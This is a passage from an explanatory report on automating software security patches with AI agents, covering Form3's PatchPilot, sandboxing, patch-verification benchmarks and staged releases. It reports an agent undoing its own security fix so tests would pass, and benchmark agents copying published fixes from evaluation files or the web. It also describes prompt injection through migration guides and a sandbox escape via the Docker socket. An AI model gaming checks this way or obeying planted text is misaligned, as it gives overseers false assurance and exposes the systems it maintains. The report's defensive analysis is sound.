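When the tests failed, however, the agent tended to undo its own changes, which made the tests pass but also brought the vulnerability back. Form3 now tells the agent to repair failures with further changes and to keep the security fix in place. The agent can fail to follow such an instruction, so a deterministic program should also scan the image after every attempt. A public version of PatchPilot scans again after patching and exits with an error if vulnerabilities remain, according to its manual, which Ecosyste.ms' *PatchPilot* (2026) reproduces. It gives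 a different error if a check that used to pass now fails.

The public version also limits the agent to operating-system packages in containers. Fixed rules update the dependency files for Go, Python, Java and several other languages. Teams can tell the program to ignore a vulnerability, with a reason, an owner and an expiry date. The standard checks are fairly weak. They confirm that Go code compiles and that other projects' dependency files are readable, but only the project's own tests check whether the patched software still works correctly.

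The evidence that PatchPilot works is thin. The manual reports that it cut the number of fixable vulnerabilities from 22 to none in one project, which Johner himself helps to maintain. Johner's talk gives no figures for how often engineers accept, change or reject Form3's pull requests. The talk is better evidence of what goes wrong when a company runs such a system, a subject on which Johner is unusually frank.

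PatchPilot writes the patches, but people still review, approve and merge every one, even though Johner's talk has "production code access" in its title.

### Keeping the credentials away from the agent

PatchPilot as a whole can change code in Form3's repositories, open pull requests and start the tests. After the team put it into production, Form3's security staff asked whether it was automation or "a supply chain incident waiting to happen". Johner thinks this was a fair question.

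The team gave the dangerous permissions only to the controller. The agent can edit files in its working directory and build images, but it doesn't have the credentials to push code or start the test system. An engineer can read the controller's source code to see exactly when it will push a change.

The split matters because the agent reads a lot of text that Form3 didn't write. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such text, hoping that a model will follow them. An agent patching the shop's file-reading library might open the library's migration guide and find a line telling it to run a script to complete the upgrade. Johner notes that hostile text could also appear in source code, release notes, vulnerability advisories and test logs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds pull requests and projects' standing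 instruction files for AI agents.

Form3 tells its agent which directories and logs not to trust. It also plants text in test repositories to try to trick the agent into doing something malicious. The text is in an outdated function in one repository, and in a migration guide that the function refers to in another. Johner says these tests work well for known tricks, but he doesn't consider the problem solved and expects there are attack routes his team hasn't thought of.

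Withholding credentials limits what a deceived agent can do directly, but it doesn't make the patch safe. If hostile text causes the agent to add a back door to the order service, the controller will use its own credentials to commit the back door with the rest of the patch. The controller's check for empty files and stray programs won't catch it. The test system will then run the code, so it shouldn't hold any production passwords. NVIDIA's guidance covers containing the agent and expressly excludes the risk of manipulated output.

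At Form3, the person who reviews the pull request is supposed to catch this. But the patch in Johner's demonstration changed about 70,000 lines after a few dependency updates, which is more than any reviewer will read. Most of those lines were probably library code that the project keeps in its own repository. A program could compare the copied library files with the publisher's release and hide those that match, so the reviewer sees only what the agent wrote. Otherwise, reviewers at Form3 may catch little more than the tests do.

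### How the Docker socket defeated the sandbox

Form3 also ran the agent in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the rest of the machine. The difficulty was step 3, in which the agent needs Docker to build an image and check its own work. Form3 at first gave it access to the host machine's Docker service through the Docker socket, which programs use to send commands to that service.

The Docker service usually runs with full administrator rights on the host. An agent that can send commands to the service can have it start a new container with access to the whole machine. Through that container, the agent could read other programs' memory and passwords or install a key for logging in later. The sandbox restricts the agent but not the Docker service that acts on its behalf. Johner describes this as "game over". Form3 ran PatchPilot this way in production for a time before it stopped, and Johner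 doesn't report that the agent ever misused the access.

The team looked at several other tools for restricting Linux programs and for building images without Docker's full powers. Johner found that they didn't combine well with containers and that none could contain a Docker service running on the host. The new design puts the agent and a separate Docker service inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. If the agent breaks out of a container, it is still inside the virtual machine.

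Copy Fail is a good argument for this design. A deceived agent in an ordinary container could have used the flaw to take over the host, even without access to the Docker socket. According to CERT/CC, an attacker can't use the flaw to get from a virtual machine to the host. NVIDIA recommends giving the sandbox a separate kernel.

The agent still needs the internet to download packages. In Form3's design, all its traffic goes through one program on the host, which allows or blocks connections by destination. The controller has a short list of allowed destinations, such as GitHub. The agent's list depends on the project, because Java and Python programs get their libraries from different places. Even a strict list leaves a gap if it includes a site where anyone can publish. Johner calls the design early work, so Form3 has less experience with it than with the failed arrangement it replaced.

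### Products that write fixes

Companies can now buy agents that do similar work. The one described in GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) starts when someone assigns it an alert from a scanner. It reads the relevant files, writes a fix and reruns CodeQL, GitHub's tool for analysing source code, to see whether the alert has gone. If it hasn't, the agent tries again, then opens a draft pull request for a person to review. The process usually takes two to four minutes. Unlike PatchPilot, the agent mainly targets mistakes in the organisation's own code, which no dependency bot can repair.

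Microsoft offers a similar agent to users of Azure DevOps, its service for storing and building code. *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies* (Jiang, 2026) announced in October that the agent can also repair vulnerable dependencies and handle alerts from other companies' scanners. A person selects the alert, the agent proposes a change, and the team decides whether to merge it. Microsoft tells users to review and test each suggestion because it may be wrong, incomplete or insecure.

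| System | What starts the work | What the agent produces | Where a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchPilot at Form3 | A scan by a fixed program | Edited files | Before merging |
| GitHub's agentic autofix | A person or program assigns an alert | A draft pull request | Before merging |
| Microsoft's Agentic Autofix | A person selects an alert | A pull request | Before merging |
| Root's patched images | Publication of a vulnerability | A finished image | When the customer chooses to install it, unless that is automatic |

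GitHub and Microsoft intend people to approve their products' fixes before merging them, but each team has to enforce this through its own repository's rules. GitHub lets programs assign alerts to the agent, so a team could have every new alert start a fix. If the repository accepts changes without review, a short script could then merge the fix. A team that wants people to approve agent-written code should therefore require review in the repository's settings and deny the agent permission to change those settings.

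Both companies also let the agent take guidance from the repository. Jiang gives the example of instructions to use the team's approved function for checking user input. Instruction files like these should lead to better patches, but anyone who can edit them can influence every later patch. NVIDIA recommends never giving agents write access to them. By the same reasoning, the shop should treat an edit to these files as a change to its safeguards and have a person approve it.

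Since September 2026, GitHub's agent has also been able to save the pattern of a fix and reuse it, according to *GitHub's Security Autofix Agent Now Remembers What It Fixed* (Smith, 2026). The software checks each saved fact against the current code before using it and deletes facts that go unused for 28 days. GitHub's AI code reviewer can use the same memory, which could help it spot mistakes the team has made before. But if the agent saves a bad pattern, the reviewer may accept the next patch that follows it, so the shop shouldn't count that reviewer as an independent check.

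InfoQ (2026) observes that many enterprise platforms present AI as an assistant that works within existing controls and do not let agents change production independently. It is less clear whether Root, a company that sells patched images and libraries, fits this pattern. One Root brochure says that its agents start work when a vulnerability becomes public and have a tested patch ready in 15 to 40 minutes, while another gives an average of 180 seconds. Root says it also offers backported fixes for libraries, so that customers can stay on their current versions.

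Root's customers never see a pull request. The shop's nightly updater could fetch Root's newest image, test it and deploy it, and to the shop this would look like any other base-image rebuild, the kind of update best suited to unattended deployment. But an agent may have written code in the image that nobody at the shop has read. The Five Eyes agencies' distinction between automatic updaters and agents doesn't settle this case, because the shop is running an updater and its supplier is running an agent. Before treating these images like ordinary rebuilds, the shop should ask Root whether a person reviews each patch and how the patches are tested.

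## Checking a patch's origin, effect and side effects

A patch can come from a supplier such as Root, from a library's maintainers or from the shop's own agent. Before releasing a patch from any of these sources, the pipeline needs to confirm that it is authentic, that it closes the flaw and that the service otherwise behaves as before. A malicious release of the file-reading library could repair the flaw and pass every test while also sending customers' uploads to an attacker.

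### Is the update authentic?

A publisher can sign a release with a private key that only the publisher should hold. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the file hasn't changed since the key's holder signed it. For a container image, the signature covers the digest. A digest identifies an image but doesn't show who made it, and an attacker's image has a valid digest too. The pipeline can check the signature before each release, and Kubernetes add-ons can block images that a named publisher hasn't signed.

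Build provenance is a signed record from the build service that shows how the publisher made the file, which a signature on the file alone doesn't. It lists the source code the service used, the steps it ran and the digest of the result. Checking this record can expose a package that someone swapped for the original or built on a laptop from altered code. The shop has to specify which repository and build service it expects, because an attacker can get genuine provenance for a package built from their own repository.

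These checks are weaker when an attacker takes over a publisher's account. On 8 September 2025, Josh Junon, who maintained several small JavaScript packages, received an email that imitated the support staff of npm, the main JavaScript registry. The email asked Junon to renew the account's two-factor login on a website the attacker controlled. The attacker used the stolen login to publish new versions of 18 packages with more than two billion combined downloads a week, including `chalk` and `debug`. The added code ran in people's browsers and redirected cryptocurrency payments to the attacker.

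Most of the malicious versions were available for only about two hours. But many projects accept any newer minor version of a library, so a build that ran in those two hours could fetch the malicious code without anyone choosing it. A pipeline that deployed every successful build would have put it into production. The cloud-security company Wiz estimated that the code reached one in ten cloud environments in that time. Projects that had pinned exact versions and didn't update them that day were safe.

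The packages had valid signatures because npm signs every package it serves. A team that required provenance showing that a package came from its usual build service would have rejected them, but this check works only for projects that already publish provenance.

A waiting period would have worked better, because refusing any release younger than, say, seven days gives other people time to find malicious code. Security companies scan new packages as they appear, so the protection doesn't depend entirely on other users installing the release first. It is still incomplete, since the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool xz went unnoticed for about five weeks after its release.

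A seven-day wait also conflicts with a three-day patch deadline. If the maintainers publish a repaired library when the three days begin, the shop would miss the deadline by four days, plus however long the release takes. If testing and staged release take 12 hours, the shop can wait at most 60 hours and still meet the deadline.

Even 60 hours may be too long. In the earlier cost example, a three-day delay had a 0.5% chance of an attack costing $500,000, or an expected loss of about $35 an hour. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious and would cost the shop $2 million. Even if waiting caught every malicious release, it would save only $200 per release on average, so waiting more than about six hours would not be worthwhile. For an update that fixes no known flaw, an extra week costs very little.

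The shop therefore needs to wait about a week before installing ordinary updates, but only a few hours for urgent security fixes. Dependabot similarly exempts security updates from its optional waiting period. The shorter wait should apply only if a reviewed entry in a vulnerability database names the repaired version, because anyone who steals a publisher's account can write "security fix" in the release notes. The pipeline should then install that exact version, even if a newer one is available. Junon's attacker had no such entry, so the pipeline would have held the malicious versions for the full week.

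### Does the patch close the flaw?

The simplest test is to replay an attack. The pipeline starts the old image in an isolated environment and uploads the malicious file. If the attack fails there, the test is faulty, and a pass on the new image would be meaningless. If the attack works, the pipeline repeats it on the new image, where it should fail, and then uploads a normal file to check that uploads still work. Some flaws appear only on some runs, so Le, Shi and Xing (2026) ran each attack ten times in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*.

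Blocking one known exploit is weak evidence of a repair, because the same flaw may be reachable in other ways. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a program passed a long list of values to a function, mruby's compiler was supposed to pack them into one array, but in some cases it didn't, and another part of mruby crashed when it tried to read the missing array. The developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the supplied exploit. Because the compiler's mistake remained, a similar call to a different function could still read memory it shouldn't, and some valid programs would silently use the wrong values.

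Variant tests check for these other routes. Shen and colleagues generated theirs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. For ten minutes, one fuzzer followed the path of the known exploit and branched off at various points. A second fuzzer then explored the program more widely for another ten minutes. The first found a median of 33 new ways to trigger each flaw and the second only four, so a team with little time should start from the known exploit.

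These variants caught many bad patches in tests on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. Patches by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked the supplied exploit in 97.2% of cases but all the variants in only 81.7%. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent would probably do better on a typical flaw. But patching near the crash is common. On an older set of 300 flaws, 81% of the same agent's patches changed a function named in the crash report.

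The agent that writes the patch shouldn't be able to see the variant tests, or it may write a patch that satisfies only those tests. In an early version of their experiment, Le and colleagues accidentally gave the agent access to the folder of evaluation files. It found the developers' own fix there and copied it into the program. In another run, an agent searched the web for the name of the vulnerable function and found the published fix.

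Researchers count such behaviour as cheating because they want to know whether the agent can repair a flaw by itself. The shop doesn't need to know that, so if the maintainers have published a fix, the agent should look it up and use it. The pipeline can then check how much the agent's patch differs from the maintainers'.

### Does the rest of the service still work?

Regression tests check that existing features still work after a change. Most projects already have some, and they catch obvious breakage, but they are poor at telling a good security patch from a bad one. Le and colleagues ran three generations of Anthropic models on 112 past bugs in 84 projects. They also tested each patch with the tests that the project's developers had written for their own fix:

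| Model | Blocked the known exploit | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' tests for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

A third of the Opus patches that blocked the exploit failed the developers' tests. A flaw in the programming language PHP shows how this can happen. PHP's `range()` function, which makes a list of numbers between two limits, crashed if one limit was a decimal number and the other was an empty list. One possible patch rejects every such mixture of types. It stops the crash and passes PHP's old tests, but it fails the developers' new test because it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. Some patches that fail these tests would still be harmless in a particular service, such as an online shop that never mixes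 the two types.

The shop can give the old and new versions the same ordinary inputs and compare the outputs to find unwanted changes it didn't anticipate. For the file-reading library, it could have both versions read the last 10,000 customer uploads and compare the extracted text. Any difference needs an explanation. Shen and colleagues compared each AI-written patch with a correct repair they had prepared by hand. Eighteen of Codex's patches passed every check except this comparison. The researchers read all 18 and found that none had properly fixed the flaw.

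The shop has to compare the patched version with the old, vulnerable one, because if it already had a correct repair, it would deploy that. This comparison is less reliable than one with a correct repair, because a correct patch sometimes needs to change the output, as the mruby repair did. But few patches to a file-reading library should change the text of a valid invoice, so a person would have few differences to examine.

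Some of the bad patches in *PatchBench* would be easy to spot in such a comparison. One agent prevented a crash in the network-analysis tool nDPI by deleting the code that extracted details of encrypted connections. Another stopped a memory error in a library that reads 3D models, but changed the number of faces in the resulting model. A few patches added a safety check so broad that it rejected valid files along with the malicious ones.

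For a whole service, the shop can record real customer requests and replay them against both versions. This covers combinations that its developers didn't think to test. Each version needs its own copy of the database, and a fake payment provider so that the replay doesn't charge customers again. The shop should also remove personal details from the recordings. Order numbers and timestamps will differ every time, so the shop can replay the requests twice against the old version to find out which differences to ignore. Shen and colleagues similarly ran their correct repair three times and discarded results that varied.

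A week of recorded traffic may not include rare requests, such as a gift card refund, and replaying it on a quiet test system won't reveal faults that appear only in production.

This table uses the *PatchBench* results to estimate how much each set of checks is worth. The first two rows use averages over 11 agents. The third uses Codex's results, because Shen and colleagues inspected its accepted patches by hand. The last column applies the earlier cost example, in which harmful patches do $20,000 of damage each and a reviewer catches half of them.

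| Checks before release | Share of accepted patches that are bad | Damage a reviewer would prevent, per patch |
|---|---|---|
| The known exploit only | 45% | $4,500 |
| Variants, existing tests and a search for new memory errors | 15% | $1,500 |
| The same, plus comparison of outputs | 7% | $700 |

Waiting for approval cost $2,500 per patch in that example. The shop should therefore wait for a reviewer if its only check is an exploit replay, but deploy without one if it runs either of the fuller sets of checks. The calculation assumes that an incomplete fix does as much damage as a broken feature, which overstates the case for review. It also assumes that the shop's checks are as good as those of the researchers, who had a correct repair to compare with. A 7% rate of bad patches is still far too high for anything that could corrupt the order records.

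An incomplete fix usually leaves the service no more exposed than before, but the team may believe the service is safe, close the ticket and switch uploads back on.

### The FLAWED study and its critics

The most disputed evidence on AI-written patches comes from the password-manager company 1Password. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (short for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects"), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 on six flaws that became public between March and May 2026. One was Copy Fail, and the others were in the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the Spring AI library and Google's Gemini command-line tool. The researchers chose serious flaws whose correct fixes involved several files, functions or paths through the code.

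Each model made 540 attempts at each flaw. The researchers combined three working environments with nine prompts and ran every combination 20 times. Some prompts contained correct guidance about the flaw, and others contained mistakes. Of the 6,480 attempts, the researchers excluded 400 in which the model had apparently looked for the published fix. The results for the remaining 6,080, from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), were:

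| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and preserved behaviour | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the last group failed to close the flaw. A Japanese news report, *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (山下, 2026), puts the share of patches that left the flaw open at 51.5% and the share that added a new one at 4.5%, with some overlap.

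More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile, according to 1Password. In the Spring AI case, a component could run user input as code. Both models often disabled certain characters in the input, but the proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted one. 1Password says on its research page, *Off-by-1 Labs*, that only 17% of all the patches fixed the underlying flaw robustly.

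An attempt cost $2.11 on average with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, including the model's own checks. At a 26% success rate, each clean patch costs only roughly $8 to $11, but someone still has to work out which quarter of the patches are clean. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Wheeler (2026) quotes the researchers' view that judging a patch with confidence takes about as much understanding as writing a correct one.

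Critics have attacked both the grading and the experiment. The harshest is flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post that makes four main points about the grading:

- **The models graded the patches.** Mierczuk and colleagues confirm this in their description of the method. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the researchers averaged the two.
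- **The grades were unreliable.** The post cites section 2.8 of the paper, where the automatic grades matched the researchers' own in 65.9% of cases.
- **One reference fix was faulty.** The graders compared patches with the maintainers' fixes. According to the post, the Copy Fail fix they used contained an off-by-one error, a mistake of one in a count or position, which the kernel's developers corrected in their next change.
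- **There was no human baseline.** Nobody measured how often human programmers would have fixed the same flaws cleanly.

The third point matters most for an unattended pipeline. The post cites the paper's count of 248 Copy Fail patches that repeated the maintainers' mistake. The researchers found these by comparing the code directly, but the AI graders noticed only 24. Counting all 248 would raise the recorded share of patches that added a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8%. The post also cites many Chrome patches that moved the flaw to another part of the program, many of which the graders scored as clean.

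Both errors made the models look better than they were, which weakens the post's charge that 1Password spread disinformation to make AI patches look bad. The researchers also disclosed the errors themselves, although flyingpenguin is right that they should have corrected the headline figures or put the warning beside them. The post also points out that maintainers' first fixes were defective in both cases where the paper allows a check. These cases show that people also write faulty patches, but two are too few to set a baseline for how often.

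Other criticisms suggest that the study underestimated the models. Wheeler reports that the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the data and found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests. The researchers also used the models' default reasoning settings instead of the highest. In the reviewed data, 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the supplied exploit. Trail of Bits says that this is far too generous a measure of successful repair, and the *PatchBench* results support that. The company was not neutral, since it had worked with OpenAI on a patching programme that the study criticised. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the paper contained arithmetic errors and overlooked earlier research, and that its "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry.

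1Password revised the paper on 26 October 2026. The new title limits the claim to "complex, novel vulnerabilities", and the company now accepts that its test conditions may have reduced the models' performance. The main percentages did not change.

The published success rates for prompts with correct guidance probably differ because 1Password's 31% counts only clean fixes, while flyingpenguin's 65.0% counts every patch that closed the flaw, including those that changed other behaviour. The figures for wrong guidance fit this explanation, as 山下 gives 7.4% for clean fixes and flyingpenguin gives 15.2% for all fixes. With either kind of guidance, about half of the patches that closed the flaw were clean. 1Password's summary puts 15% for wrong guidance next to its 31% for correct guidance, so it appears to mix the two measures. The 47% success rate in CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated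 patches are broken* probably reflects a similar confusion, since it is close to the 46.1% of patches that closed the flaw without adding another.

For the shop, the finding about wrong guidance may be more useful than any of the averages. According to 山下, the models sometimes followed a mistaken suggestion even after their own tools had found evidence against it. A scanner's alert or an engineer's hurried note could mislead an agent in the same way. The pipeline should therefore give the agent the exploit and the published description of the flaw, but leave out any unchecked guess about the cause.

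The 6,080 patches were repeated attempts at six hard problems, and success varied widely between problems, so the large number can make the results look more precise than they are. The results are better evidence of how patches fail than of how often a patch to the order service would fail.

### Easier flaws and newer models

CVE-Bench, a benchmark of 20 flaws in 18 Python projects, is closer to the shop's situation. Its creator excluded flaws that needed major redesign, so most of the correct fixes were small. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) reports 300 runs by five models. In each run, the agent could read and edit files and run the project's tests, but had at most 20 turns. Hidden security tests then checked the result. The best model, gpt-5.5, succeeded in 50% of its runs, and in 60% of those where it had the full public description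 of the flaw. Four of the 20 flaws were never fixed by any model.

Some failed patches would have passed a pipeline's checks. JupyterHub, a system for sharing programming notebooks, had two exceptions to its rule blocking forged requests from other websites. A smaller model, gpt-5.4-mini, found the right file but removed the wrong exception. Every existing test passed, although attackers could still use the other exception.

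Tests can also reject good patches. Five of the hidden tests originally failed valid repairs that differed from the maintainers', and correcting those tests raised the models' success rates by three to seven percentage points. If the shop's pipeline rejects a patch, the test may be wrong, so the agent should send the case to a person after a few attempts instead of changing a good patch until it passes.

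Newer models are better at repairing flaws. When Shen and colleagues ran GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same open-source agent, GPT-5 properly repaired 42.3% of flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 58.2%. The share in which they blocked the supplied exploit barely changed, from 96.2% to 98.1%. A team that measured only blocked exploits would have missed most of the improvement and trusted the older model far too much. Raising the spending limit per flaw from $5 to $25 increased Codex's repair rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and none of the 11 agents could repair 67 of the 213 flaws.

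### Systems built to repair flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested specialised systems in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together, the systems found 54 and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11.

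The total of 43 combines the work of all seven teams, so a company that bought one system should expect less. The competition's checks also let some bad patches through. Shen and colleagues cite a later study of the winning team's system and Claude Code in which 16% to 38% of patches that had passed every automatic check still behaved incorrectly. They then tested the top three systems themselves, with newer models:

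| System | Blocked the supplied exploit | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (first place) | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (second place) | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck (third place) | 46.5% | 29.6% |
| Codex, for comparison | 97.2% | 59.2% |

The specialised systems did worse than the general-purpose agent, partly because their designers had built them around the weaknesses of older models. One part of Atlantis, for example, could change only one function per patch. Elaborate rules that a company builds around today's model may limit the next one in the same way. Checks on the finished patch are a safer use of effort because they work no matter what wrote it.

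Bulkhead, a research system, has stronger checks for one kind of flaw. Programs that manage containers often copy files between a container and its node, with administrator rights on the node. After the program checks a file's location, a malicious container can replace the file with a link to something sensitive on the node. The program then follows the link, which may give the attacker control of the node.

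Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bulkhead*, describe how the system repairs such a flaw:

1. An AI model writes a patch for the particular program.
2. The system checks that the program still builds.
3. A model checker, a tool that searches through the possible sequences of steps in a simplified description of a program, looks for one in which the attacker still succeeds or a legitimate copy fails.
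4. If it finds one, the AI model receives that sequence and tries again.
5. When the search finds nothing more, the system tests the patched program by running it.

This is stronger than replaying exploits because the attacker's swap has to happen at exactly the right moment, which an ordinary test might never hit. Bulkhead found 20 previously unknown flaws in 18 of the 82 projects it examined, and Fan and colleagues sent its patches to the maintainers for review. The method suits these flaws because they all break the same rule, which researchers can write down once and reuse, whereas there is no ready-made rule for how the shop should calculate a discount.

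Fan and colleagues also give a good reason to keep old exploits. Developers had fixed a timing flaw in how containers attach storage, but accidentally reintroduced it in 2021 while fixing a different flaw, and it remained until it was disclosed in 2023. If the shop adds every exploit it has replayed to its permanent tests, a later patch can't undo an earlier one unnoticed.

### Which patches need a human reader

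The checks are most reliable for patches that come from outside the organisation and that many others will use. For these, the organisation mainly has to confirm that the patch is genuine and that its own service still works. For code that an agent has just written, the checks also have to establish that the repair is correct, and so far they do this poorly.

| Patch | Checks it must pass | Does a person need to read it? |
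|---|---|---|
| Base-image rebuild, or a fix that a Linux distribution has backported | Signature, normal start and unchanged outputs | No |
| Minor library update that fixes no known flaw | The same, after a week's wait | No |
| Library version that a reviewed vulnerability entry names as the fix | Signature, a wait of a few hours, exploit replay if an exploit exists, and unchanged outputs on real files | No, unless outputs differ |
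| Maintainers' fix that an agent has adapted to an older version | Exploit replay, variants, the maintainers' own tests and unchanged outputs | Yes, mainly where it differs from the original |
| Agent's own repair | All of these that exist | Yes |

If a supplier's agents write its fixes, as Root's do, its images belong in one of the last two rows unless someone at the supplier reads each patch.

Some types of flaw may eventually justify exceptions to human review. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), an analysis of 319 AI-written patches for 64 flaws in Java programs, found that the models fixed 45% of the flaws that caused endless loops but none of those caused by poor checking of input. The shop's file-reading flaw is an input-checking flaw. A vice president at the software-security company Veracode told CyberScoop that automation can easily patch SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands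 into ordinary input, but that cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, often needs a person. Even a 45% success rate is too low to remove the human reviewer. Newer models may also differ in which flaws they fix most reliably.

The same vice president suggested having a second automated tool review the code, so that people can concentrate on the cases it flags. That could save time, but the AI graders in the FLAWED study missed nine in ten of the patches with the kernel error, even though a different model had cross-checked each one. A second model's approval should therefore not count as a human review, and it can't replace running the program.

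An agent's patch could still be useful before anyone has read it. If attackers are using a flaw on a Saturday night, a patch that blocks their exploit and leaves ordinary outputs unchanged may be a better temporary safeguard than switching off uploads, even if it misses some variants. Deploying it, like any unattended release, requires prior approval and a way to undo every effect. The shop should also keep the ticket open until a person has read the patch, and have the pipeline switch off uploads if nobody has read it by Monday evening.

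## Releasing in stages and stopping automatically

No test environment matches production exactly, so a patch that passes every check can still fail there. A staged release limits the damage by giving the new version to a few customers, waiting, and continuing only if nothing has gone wrong. Usually nobody is watching a release that goes out without human approval, so a program has to detect faults and stop the release.

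### From one container to every region

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, groups its data centres into regions. Each region has several availability zones, which AWS keeps separate so that one breakdown doesn't affect them all. In comments to NIST, AWS (2021) described how its own teams typically release a change:

1. The pipeline starts the new version in one container or virtual machine, which handles at most 10% of the requests in its zone or region.
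2. It replaces the other copies in that zone, at most a third of them at a time.
3. It does the same in the region's other zones, one after another. AWS starts with a region that gets few requests.
4. It moves on to a busy region, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code.
5. It releases to larger and larger groups of regions, for example three, then twelve, then the rest. Each group starts with single machines again, and the pipeline never changes two zones of the same region at once.

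After each stage, the pipeline waits for a period that engineers call bake time, which gives slow-acting faults time to appear. During the release and the bake time, it monitors alarms for failed requests, slow responses, high processor or memory use, and errors in the logs. If an alarm goes off, the pipeline restores the old version, often before the on-call engineer has responded.

Alarms for the whole service can miss a fault in one container. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the service's overall error rate is only 1%. AWS therefore measures the single machine separately. Its pipelines also monitor the team's other services, because a fault in the order service might first appear as errors in the payment service. The pipelines don't start a release while an alarm is active.

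AWS says that engineers don't watch most of these releases, but they are not strictly unattended, because a colleague has to approve every change before it is merged. The process shows that a large company is willing to let a program release changes that people have reviewed. AWS gives no figures for how often its releases fail.

The shop has one region and three containers, so it needs fewer stages. A router could send 5% of requests to one new container, then a third of them, then all.

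### How many requests a canary needs

The canary is the small part of production that gets the new version first. How soon it reveals a fault depends mostly on how many requests it handles.

Suppose a large service gets 1,000 requests a second and sends 5% of them, or 3,000 a minute, to the canary. If 0.1% of requests normally fail, the canary produces about three errors a minute. A fault that raises the failure rate to 1% would increase that to 30, and a program could detect the difference within a minute. Across the whole service, the same fault would only raise errors from 60 a minute to 87.

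Rarer faults take longer to appear. By the rule of three, a fault that affects one request in 10,000 needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The canary handles that many in ten minutes. A shop with 600 orders an hour would send only 30 of them to a 5% canary, so it would have to wait much longer:

| How often the fault occurs | Requests for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Wait at 50 requests a second | Wait at 30 orders an hour |
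|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 seconds | 10 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 minutes | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 17 hours | 11 years |
| Only in a nightly job | Not applicable | Until the job has run | Until the job has run |

The shop can't copy a large company's waiting times. It could give the canary a third of its traffic, which would cut the wait from ten hours to an hour and a half but expose a third of its customers to any fault in the patch. For rarer faults, it has to rely on replaying recorded requests before the release.

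A fault that has appeared once may still go unnoticed, because the large service's canary produces about 30 ordinary errors in ten minutes. The canary and an equally large group running the old version would each need about 2.3 million requests, or more than 12 hours of traffic, to tell an error rate of 0.11% from one of 0.1% with 95% reliability. Having the program look for new kinds of error is much quicker. One "cannot read order record" message is enough to stop a release if the old version never produces it.

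Some serious faults produce no errors. A version that miscalculates every price still responds quickly and reports success, so an error-rate check would let it through. The shop should therefore also measure the average order value, the share of payments that succeed and the number of refunds. Google recommends choosing a few measurements that reflect problems customers would notice, perhaps no more than a dozen. If each of twelve independent measurements had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about one good release in nine would be stopped.

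AWS bases the bake time on traffic as well as elapsed time. For example, a pipeline may have to wait for at least 100 requests to a particular function. That is enough to catch a fault that affects at least 3% of those requests, but not one that affects a much smaller share.

### Comparing the canary with a control group

A sudden rise in errors may have a cause unrelated to the patch, such as trouble at a payment provider. In that case, a control group running the old version at the same time would show the same rise.

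Argo Rollouts' *Experiment CRD* describes how to set up a fair comparison on Kubernetes:

1. Argo Rollouts starts two new containers, one from the old image and one from the new.
2. The router sends 5% of requests to each, and the existing containers keep the other 90%.
3. Both run for an hour while a monitoring system records their error rates and response times.
4. A statistical test compares the two sets of measurements.
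5. If the canary fails the test, Argo Rollouts aborts the release.

Containers that are already running can make a poor control group because they may have been up for weeks. A new container often responds slowly at first because it has no cached results yet, so the canary could look worse even if the patch were harmless. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the makers of Spinnaker, another open-source release tool, recommends a control group of the same age and size as the canary, with the same type and amount of traffic. Google also warns against comparing the service before and after a release, since customers may behave differently at noon and at midnight.

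The example from Argo Rollouts uses the Mann-Whitney test. For response times, the test ranks the measurements from both containers together and checks whether the canary's tend to rank higher than chance would explain. The version described in Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* reports a difference only at the 98% confidence level and ignores small differences.

This strictness prevents false alarms, but it also lets some bad versions through. In one of Spinnaker's examples, the canary's responses are 23% slower and the team's limit is 20%, yet the canary passes because the measurements vary too much to be sure. Passing therefore means only that the test found no clear harm. A service with little traffic is especially likely to pass because its measurements are too uncertain.

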